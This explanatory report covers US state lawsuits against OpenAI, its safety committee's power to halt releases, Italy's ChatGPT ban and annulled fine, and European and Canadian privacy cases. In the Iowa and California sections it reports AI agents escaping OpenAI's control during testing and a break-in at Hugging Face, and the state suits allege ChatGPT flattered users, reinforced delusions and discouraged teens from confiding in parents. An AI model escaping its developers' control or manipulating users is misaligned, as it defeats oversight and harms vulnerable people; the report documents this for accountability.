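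## What have US state attorneys general done?

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and some asked judges to restrict how the company designs or tests its models. By early December, none of the suits appeared to have produced a ruling or a settlement. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success in 2025, when OpenAI promised them that its safety committee would keep the power to halt a release. They obtained that promise under charity and corporate law, which doesn't give them similar power over most other developers.

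### How state consumer law differs from Section 5

Every state bans deceptive business practices, often in words close to those of Section 5. The main difference is that most attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation. In Florida the maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

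Some states also define unfairness more broadly than the FTC does. Florida's courts can find a practice unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical or unscrupulous, a test that the FTC gave up decades ago. EPIC's reliance on government AI policies is a weak point in its complaint to the FTC, but it would be a stronger argument in Florida. Florida also argues that OpenAI's conduct meets the FTC's stricter test, presumably in case the judge prefers that one.

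Attorneys general can also use older doctrines such as public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large, whether or not the people in danger are anyone's customers.

A group that hears nothing from the FTC can write to fifty state offices, and a new FTC chairman can't drop a state's case. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which probably helps a complaint that makes the news. But an attorney general is as free as the FTC to ignore a complaint. A state's order also formally protects only its own residents, though a company may find it simpler to change a chatbot everywhere.

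State attorneys general often work together. In August 2025, 44 of them warned a dozen AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). In June 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with a joint investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). New York and California lead the investigation. New York's subpoena covers advertising, health data, how OpenAI keeps people using ChatGPT, and the company's internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

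### The Texas investigations

In December 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, began investigating Character.AI and fourteen other companies under state laws on children's online safety and data privacy. In August 2025 he opened another investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's platform for building chatbot characters, had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools, and he sent both companies civil investigative demands. He said that chatbots could pose as licensed professionals and promise privacy while the companies logged the conversations and used them for advertising.

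Two months earlier, the Consumer Federation of America and its allies had sent every state their complaint about therapy chatbots, which made much the same allegations against the same two companies. The Texas investigation is therefore probably the American one most likely to have started partly because of a complaint. But Paxton didn't credit the complaint, and he acted four days after Reuters published its report on Meta's internal chatbot rules.

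Both companies replied that they tell users the characters aren't real professionals. Texas does not appear to have announced a result from either investigation. Kentucky went to court first, suing Character.AI in January 2026. Other states could adapt Kentucky's claims to their own consumer and privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

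### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It filed in a state court in Highlands County and also sued Sam Altman, seeking to hold him personally liable. Four of the ten counts are based on Florida's consumer protection statute. The others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

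The deception claims start from OpenAI's advertising, including the claim in one post that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made teenagers dependent on it. It also accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, and Altman of pushing out GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without sufficient review. Florida's case is close to the hypothetical one against Larch, except that Florida can point to people it says the model harmed.

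Florida is seeking civil penalties, damages and an injunction that would require OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida doesn't ask the court to take ChatGPT off the market, but it does ask for an end to every unfair practice it lists, including offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". A judge who granted that request would have to decide how much testing is adequate, which no US court has yet done for a frontier model.

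A claim of false advertising rests on ordinary consumer law, so it is more secure than a claim of defective design, which requires the court to treat a chatbot as a product. A federal judge in Orlando did so in May 2025, when she allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Her decision doesn't bind the Florida state courts, but the attorney general can cite it. He has disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

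### The suits of October 2026

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states coordinated the suits, but eight judges will consider similar claims separately, so OpenAI could win in some states and lose in others.

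The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They accuse the company of hiding the risks, which they say include dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouragement of self-harm or violence. Arizona adds that ChatGPT has discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they shared with it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

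*Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the suits also cover the AI agents that escaped OpenAI's control. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) had already raised this issue in August, writing to OpenAI on behalf of fifteen states about the break-in at Hugging Face and complaining that the company never confirmed that its test environment was really isolated.

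The eight states suing OpenAI want changes to ChatGPT, damages and civil penalties. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the penalties could reach $50,000 per violation and that the states also want user data deleted. Some would go further and restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This condition would apply to development, before there was any product to sell.

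The request to ban self-improving models is also the one a judge is most likely to refuse. An injunction should fit the violation, and such a ban does little for a teenager who got bad advice from ChatGPT. The states would do better to tie the request to false statements about how OpenAI tests its models. Even then, a judge might order only a correction, as with Larch. There is also no agreed test for whether a model is aligned, so the court would have to choose one.

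OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a reasonable objection to making policy by lawsuit, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled its own users.

These suits follow a method the states used against Meta. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young people on social media, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The case took almost three years and didn't concern chatbots, but it suggests that a coordinated group of states can force a very large company to change a product.

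### California's suit over unreleased models

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing of unreleased models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs of their escape for weeks. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

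The unfair competition claim depends on what OpenAI told people. Bonta says the company assured customers and the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant monitoring. The nuisance claim doesn't require a customer or a promise. If the court accepts it, anyone who owns a computer connected to the internet could count as part of the endangered public, and so could the hospital patients whom Section 5 probably doesn't protect. This case therefore comes closest so far to covering the internal use of dangerous models.

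Nuisance law is unpredictable, though. A California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint companies in 2017 because they had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar theory about opioid painkillers in 2021, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products. Bonta's advantages are that he is suing in California and can point to real break-ins. OpenAI could argue that it has since fixed the environment and that a court therefore has nothing left to stop.

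Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It said it had published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, even a large state's investigators may have to go to court to see how a developer runs its tests.

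Bonta appears to have started the suit on his own initiative. He said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### OpenAI's restructuring and the power to halt a release

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later put its business into a company that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control so it could raise money more easily. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's oversees the charity because it is incorporated there. Anyone who objected to the plan could therefore petition both attorneys general.

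Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to stop the plan, and dozens of California non-profits petitioned Bonta. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that many of the legal arguments in one petition "collapse under a fair account of the facts". By then it had already conceded the main point, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Companies rarely credit outside pressure in this way, so there is stronger evidence that the petitions had influence than there is for any complaint to the FTC about AI.

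The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, and the right to appoint the company's board, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained a list of commitments.

The most relevant term of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the charity's board, require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. When the company's directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders'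 profits.

The committee can halt a release. Bonta can't halt one himself or make the committee do it. If OpenAI ignored the committee or took away its authority, he could ask the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the agreement. The groups that petitioned him can't, because they aren't parties to it. OpenAI must notify him before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the clause doesn't require his consent. He can hire experts at the charity's expense to review certain corporate changes, such as a sale of control, but not to review a model.

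Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the charity must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year. Otherwise the same people would be on both sides of any dispute over a release.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had never resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony in a September update and noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee intervened. The delays might predate the agreement, because the committee has had its authority since September 2024.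 The attorneys general preserved a check that OpenAI had already created, and made it harder to remove.

The coalition also doubts that part-time directors can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. It found no sign that the committee had its own staff, and ten months after the restructuring Kolter was still the only director who sat only on the charity's board. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the break-in at Hugging Face. The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented that attack, because the models were still in testing, but its remit also covers how OpenAI develops them.

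When Bonta sued in November, he relied on consumer and nuisance law rather than the agreement, even though the agreement requires OpenAI's executives to meet his office every quarter and the company to provide timely information about its operations. He may have found the committee's powers too indirect, or he may be saving a separate case for later.

Attorneys general could take the same approach with few other developers. Charity law applied to OpenAI because it had promised its assets to a charitable purpose. Google, Meta and Anthropic didn't start as charities, so an attorney general who wanted similar commitments from them would need other leverage, such as a strong consumer protection case.

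### Has a settlement changed a chatbot?

No public state settlement appears to have required changes to a general-purpose chatbot. The closest is OpenAI's promise, in its agreement with California, to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens". That promise would be hard to enforce in court because it specifies no measures or deadline.

Texas has settled with a smaller company, Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the AI makes serious false statements) of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, thought the figure was probably inaccurate. In the settlement, announced in September 2024, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain how it calculates such figures or have an independent auditor check them, and it must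 tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The case shows how a state can challenge a safety statistic, but hospitals could go on using the same model, and the settlement mainly changed what Pieces says about it.

### Could federal law block these suits?

Since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress that November to oppose a renewed attempt. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

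An executive order can't cancel a state law. Congress can, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. If a future federal statute blocked only laws written specifically for AI, attorneys general could still sue under general consumer law, which treats a false claim about a chatbot like a false claim about a car. EPIC makes the same point about existing law in its article *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*: "No law has an AI exemption."

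A broader statute could block any state action that "regulates" AI models, and OpenAI would then argue that an order to redesign ChatGPT counts as regulation. The last version of the 2025 moratorium spared general laws on deceptive practices, but only if they didn't place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. Under such wording, a penalty for false advertising would probably survive, an order to add parental controls might, and a ban on developing self-improving models almost certainly would not.

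## What came of the complaints about ChatGPT's launch in Europe and Canada?

A complaint in Canada led to detailed findings against OpenAI, but only after three years. Complaints in Poland, France, Austria and Norway have not led to a published decision. The Italian authority acted on press reports, not a complaint. Its order took ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks in 2023 and led OpenAI to change how it informed users and checked their ages. A €15 million fine followed, but a court later annulled it.

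### Italy's emergency order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned from the press about a bug on 20 March 2023 that had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details, and it opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 30 March, the day CAIDP filed its GPT-4 complaint in Washington, the Garante's president signed an emergency order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to Italian users.

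The bug affected at most 440 people in Italy, and the Garante had larger concerns. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, the authority also suspected that the company:

- had told people too little about what it did with their data;
- had no legal basis for training models on that data;
- produced false information about people;
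- let children use ChatGPT without checking their age.

All of this applied equally in the rest of the EU. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment at the time, so any national authority could have acted, but no other European authority imposed a ban.

On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions. OpenAI had already sent it a letter of commitments, so the conditions were partly negotiated. The table groups them by subject.

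| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | Published a privacy policy on training and linked to it from the home, login and sign-up pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Gave Europeans a form for objections and erasure, and let users keep their conversations out of training |
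| Correct false statements about people, or erase the data if correction is technically impossible | Accepted requests by email or form, but said it was still researching correction |
| Base training on consent or legitimate interest, not on the contract with users | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users their age and keep minors out | Blocked anyone who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed |
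| Introduce real age verification by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age verification company, to check users by selfie, identity document or credit card |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | Arranged a newspaper interview and bought newspaper space without first agreeing the content |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, the day OpenAI reported that it had met the conditions due that month.

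Most of these changes were to the pages and forms around the model. OpenAI didn't have to retrain GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 or remove anyone's data from them, so Italians regained access to the same models. A ten-year-old could pass the first age check by typing a false date of birth. Yoti's checks were stricter, but OpenAI adopted them only for Italy, and the selfie check misjudged ages by an average of 1.79 years. OpenAI said that users had been able to keep their conversations out of training since launch, first by writing to customer support and from February 2023 through a form.

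Of the changes OpenAI made, the age checks most clearly resulted from the order. Before the ban, anyone could sign up without giving an age, and the Garante found that OpenAI had committed to considering age verification only after the authority stepped in. OpenAI maintained that no law required such checks and that it had complied voluntarily, but the checks were a condition for reopening.

### The €15 million fine

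The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. In January 2024 the Garante sent OpenAI a list of alleged breaches. It adopted its final decision on 2 November and published it on 20 December, according to Chiara (2025). The fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover and had three parts:

- €9 million for failings at launch in transparency, age checks and proof of a legal basis for training;
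- €5.68 million for not carrying out the information campaign as ordered;
- €320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the bug in March.

More than a third of the fine was for mishandling the Garante's publicity order rather than for ChatGPT itself. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

The finding about the legal basis depended on dates, because a company has to choose its legal basis before it starts using personal data. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the first draft of its impact assessment was from 24 February 2023, and the document in which it weighed its legitimate interest was undated. OpenAI replied that it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, had not expected it to become a major consumer service, and took on GDPR duties only once Europeans started using it as one. The Garante answered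 that a company must comply before it processes data, whether or not the product later succeeds. The Garante's view seems stronger, because OpenAI let people in Italy sign up from the start.

The Garante imposed this part of the fine because OpenAI could not prove it had settled on a legal basis in time. The penalty did not depend on whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on scraped data. The Garante referred the problem of false statements to the Irish data protection regulator, along with other breaches it considered ongoing.

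OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days. It called the decision "disproportionate", SecurityWeek reported, and went to court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

### Why a Rome court annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026, a single judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the order to run a new campaign. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not examine the rest. The full reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026).

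OpenAI set up its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. The Garante sent its list of alleged breaches on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's EU establishment, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority under the one-stop-shop. The Garante imposed its fine more than eight months later.

The GDPR doesn't explicitly cover a company that acquires a lead authority during a case. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority and jurisdiction becomes fixed only when an authority adopts a final decision. The judge concluded that the Garante had been entitled to start formal proceedings in January 2024 but should have handed the case to Ireland in February.

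The Garante had argued that it only had to transfer cases about continuing breaches to Ireland. It had sent those to Dublin and kept the breaches it fined, which in its view had ended before Ireland took the lead. The EDPB had written that its opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches, which the judge took to mean that it could also apply to finished ones. She reasoned that a court has to establish who may decide a case before it looks at the merits, and the Garante's distinction would require it to examine the breaches first. She also noted that other European authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

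The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it had informed people properly, whether it should have checked ages or whether the €15 million fine was too high. She also did not rule on the emergency order of March 2023, which OpenAI had not asked her to annul. She acknowledged that national authorities can still take urgent temporary measures when another authority is leading the case.

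The Garante took ten months after the ban just to set out its allegations. If it had finished the case before 15 February 2024, OpenAI would have had to rely on its other objections.

### Can anyone still penalise OpenAI for the launch?

Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland can take over. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), treats the judgment as a change of venue and presumes that the Irish authority will deal with the same allegations. It advises AI companies to see where they base themselves in the EU, and how quickly they get that base recognised, as a way of managing legal risk.

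*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, questions whether Ireland has power over a launch that came before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If the judge was right that Italy lost jurisdiction, and if Ireland can't punish the earlier conduct, then nobody can. The critique applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and faces investigations by about a dozen authorities. If DeepSeek opened an office and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case about its past conduct might collapse.

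The critique identifies a real gap, because the judge explained why Italy had to give up the case but not how Ireland gained power over conduct that had already ended. However, under the EDPB's 2019 opinion, the new lead authority should continue a pending case, so Ireland could rely on that opinion if it tried to pursue this one. The Rome ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for every member state.

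The new inquiries that Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in 2025 include one into X's use of personal data to train AI, but none into OpenAI. Ireland appears to have published no decision about ChatGPT's launch as of early December 2026.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, doesn't appear to have announced an appeal. In a notice on its website, it describes the decision as "temporarily removed" because of the judgment. It may hope to restore the decision, or it may have just chosen cautious wording.

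### What happened to the European complaints

In August 2023 the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's data protection authority after ChatGPT made up biographical details about him. The authority opened an inquiry in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. Olejnik tried to keep the case out of Ireland by arguing that OpenAI's Irish company did not make the decisions about personal data. France's authority had used the same argument to justify its jurisdiction when it fined Google €50 million in 2019, and noyb later used it in the complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

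Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary written the day after the Rome judgment, reports that the French authority received at least five complaints about ChatGPT and that no European authority except Italy's had published a final decision on its launch. Poland and France don't appear to have published one since.

noyb's first complaint about OpenAI went to Austria's authority on 29 April 2024. It concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong, and who could not get OpenAI to correct it or to hand over all the data it held. noyb asked the authority not to apply the one-stop-shop. The authority first tried to arrange a settlement. In June OpenAI answered the complainant's request for data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority concluded that the case was not Austria's alone.

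The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Dublin in January 2025, nearly nine months after filing, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In autumn 2026, almost two and a half years after filing, noyb's list of AI cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending. The complaint that noyb filed in Norway for Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer, is also pending in Ireland.

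One complaint about OpenAI did end in Ireland. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training, and for the names of the companies it had exchanged their data with. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch authority that October. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland six months later, and the Irish authority first wrote to OpenAI about it almost six months after that.

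OpenAI then gave the person a copy of the data it held about them and some general information about training. The person replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied. OpenAI explained that it has no index for finding a particular person in its training data. It had searched for the person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified details out of future training.

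The Irish authority thought the dispute appeared to be resolved and asked the person to object by a set date if they disagreed. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (9 May 2025), it heard nothing and so treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. The case could therefore close without the person accepting OpenAI's answer. After nineteen months, they had more information and a promise about future models, but still had no copy of the training data about themselves. The authority had not decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

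### The EU taskforce

In April 2023, two weeks after Italy's ban, the EDPB set up a taskforce to help national authorities coordinate their ChatGPT investigations. Its report of May 2024 contained only "preliminary views" because the investigations were still under way. The taskforce could not fine OpenAI or order it to do anything.

The taskforce's most useful view for complainants like Holmen concerned accuracy. It thought that users are likely to take what ChatGPT tells them about a person as fact, and that warning them about mistakes is helpful but not enough to comply with the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate. That contradicts OpenAI's defence to the Garante, which relied partly on the warnings OpenAI had shown since launch. But the taskforce's view is preliminary, and an Irish investigator could still depart from it. The complaints that would test it are still pending in Dublin.

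According to a footnote in the report, cases about continuing breaches should move to the new lead authority, which by then was Ireland's. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that several national investigations may have stalled for that reason. The taskforce had existed to coordinate authorities that each had their own power over OpenAI, but most of them lost that power, at least over continuing breaches, three months before the report came out.

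### Canada's joint investigation

The Canadian case is the clearest example of what a complaint about ChatGPT's launch could achieve. In April 2023 the federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation after someone complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent. The privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the investigation the following month. The four authorities published their findings on 6 May 2026.

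The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The investigating authorities obtained long written submissions from OpenAI, interviewed its employees, studied its internal evaluations and tested the models themselves. OpenAI had replaced both models in ChatGPT by the time the findings appeared. The authorities did not assess later models, though they consider the findings relevant to OpenAI's other products.

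All four authorities accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate purpose in developing ChatGPT. But they found that it had taken more personal information than it needed, even though it had removed some material, such as pornographic and dark web sites. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics, spread rumours about each other and post information about children.

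The authorities were more lenient about training on users' conversations. OpenAI used only a subset of these, separated them from the users' accounts and ran them through a tool that removed some identifying details. The authorities found the practice acceptable in principle but still faulted how OpenAI had informed users or obtained their consent.

#### Where the four authorities differed

Canadian law generally requires consent where the GDPR would let a company rely on legitimate interest. It makes an exception for "publicly available" information, but the definition is narrow and does not cover everything that anyone can read online. OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta authorities rejected this because some of the information was sensitive, and because people could not reasonably have expected OpenAI to train a chatbot on what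 others had posted about them. They found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, including for the use of conversations.

Quebec's authority applied a law that emphasises the duty to inform people. It found that OpenAI had not sufficiently documented how it informed the people whose data it collected, or how it obtained their consent where the law required it. As for users' conversations, the authority was satisfied with what OpenAI had told people who had an account or used the mobile app, but not with what it had told users of the free web version. It also found that OpenAI should have excluded everyone's conversations from training by default.

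The federal, British Columbia and Alberta authorities made two further findings that Quebec did not join. One was that OpenAI had been unclear about where its training data came from. Someone reading its privacy pages might not have realized that the data could include a blog or forum post about them.

The authorities also found that OpenAI had not checked how accurate its models were about individual people, although it had tested them on subjects such as mathematics and history. Its warnings about inaccuracy were not prominent enough, and GPT-3.5 gave no sources that a user could check. The authorities took a softer position than the EU taskforce, in whose view warnings would not be enough, however prominent. They criticised OpenAI for not giving users the means to judge and verify its answers, which suggests that better warnings and reliable links to sources might satisfy them.

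#### Deletion and OpenAI's response

All four authorities found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to see, correct and delete their information, and that it had released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal data. OpenAI kept the text it had scraped from the web for as long as it needed the text to train further models.

OpenAI told them that it cannot currently remove a person's information from a trained model. When a person asks for deletion, it puts their details on a blocklist that stops ChatGPT from producing them and filters them out of future training. It does this only if it can verify that the information relates to the person asking, which may be impossible for someone with a common name. A blocklist might protect Holmen from a repeat of the murder story, but it would leave the model unchanged.

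The Canadian authorities sent OpenAI a preliminary report, and the company responded with new measures, which the authorities then assessed. OpenAI made these changes even though the federal commissioner could not have ordered them. ChatGPT remained available in Canada throughout the investigation.

### Did enforcement fail?

More than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, no European fine for it stands. OpenAI could easily have afforded the €15 million Italian fine that was annulled. A final ruling would have mattered more, because other developers still don't know whether launching the way OpenAI did broke European law. The annulment also affects businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Authorities may ask whether those businesses checked for earlier findings of a breach, and there is no longer an Italian finding for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

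The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary makes this criticism but also argues that regulators achieved a good deal without fines. It cites Meta's pause in AI training, Italy's block on DeepSeek, and the changes OpenAI made within weeks of the Italian ban. OpenAI's changes support the argument well because the Garante set the conditions and OpenAI met most of them to get its service back.

OpenAI founded its Irish company six days before the ban and told the Garante that it had been preparing to do so before the bug. The commentary therefore goes too far in claiming that the European investigations pushed OpenAI to establish itself in Europe and that it would not have done so voluntarily. The wider pressure may have hastened the formal move to Ireland in February 2024, but the Garante also lost its case because of that move.

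The ban and the fine differed mostly in how much leverage they gave the regulator. During the ban, OpenAI was losing users every day and could end the loss by changing its product. The fine came nineteen months later, and OpenAI could fight it in court while ChatGPT kept running normally in Italy. The ban was therefore the more effective tool for getting the product changed, even though it settled none of the legal questions.

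Complaints contributed little to the outcome in Italy. The Garante acted on its own initiative, and OpenAI made its main changes there before Olejnik or noyb filed their complaints. The Canadian complaint led to findings and probably to some changes, but too late to affect the models it was about. To repeat the Italian result, a complainant would need to persuade an authority to use its emergency powers. For OpenAI, authorities outside Ireland would now have to use the GDPR's urgent procedure, which allows measures lasting up to three months.

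## When has a regulator delayed or stopped an AI product?

Since early 2023, regulators have delayed or interrupted an AI service or a training run at least eight times, including Italy's order against ChatGPT. The companies usually resumed with clearer notices and easier opt-outs, but seldom with a different model. Complaints probably contributed to Meta's eleven-month pause in Europe, but in most cases the regulator had started work before anyone complained, or acted without a known complaint. None of the cases was about a model's dangerous capabilities.

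The table covers the seven cases other than ChatGPT.

| Case | What the regulator used | How long the delay lasted | Did a complaint come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, 2023 | Emergency ban on using Italians' data | Under five months | None known |
| Google Bard, EU, 2023 | Questions, with no formal power | About a month | None known |
| Meta's AI training, EU, 2024–25 | A request to pause | Eleven months | Yes, in eleven countries |
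| Meta's AI training, Brazil, 2024 | Order backed by daily fines | About two months | A consumer group had raised the issue |
| Grok's training on X posts, EU, 2024 | Application to Ireland's High Court | Permanent, for one batch of posts | No, noyb complained afterwards |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Emergency ban on using Italians' data | Still in force in March 2026 | Yes, from consumer groups |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | A recommendation to suspend downloads | Ten weeks | None known |

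### Google Bard

Google released Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU in mid-June. In the week of the planned launch, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said that it had not seen an impact assessment or had a detailed briefing, and that Bard would "not now launch this week", Silicon Republic reported. The DPC had known about the plan since May and had sent Google detailed questions, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023).

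Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month late. European users could now find out how Google used their data, opt out of some uses and decide whether Google kept their conversations, according to Akin's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Google also promised the DPC a report after three months, but it announced no changes to the model itself.

The DPC used no formal power and didn't need to, because Italy had taken ChatGPT offline that spring and Google could see that the same might happen to a chatbot that launched with regulators' questions unanswered.

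In a letter of 15 June, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2023), asked Google for its impact assessments of Bard. British data protection law is very similar to the GDPR, but the ICO had less leverage because Bard had already been available in the UK for almost three months.

### How informal supervision works

The DPC calls this kind of contact "supervision". A company tells the authority its plans and sends its impact assessment. Staff ask questions and recommend changes, and the company decides how to respond. After launch, the company often has to send the authority a report on how well its safeguards work. If the talks fail, the authority can still open an inquiry or go to court.

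Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. Most of these discussions ended in recommendations, according to the commission's September 2026 report on them (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, found that AI now accounts for a quarter of the commission's contacts with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share. Transparency came up in 72% of the supervision decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

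The Data Protection Commission started 200 of its 352 supervision contacts with technology multinationals in 2025, according to its annual report.

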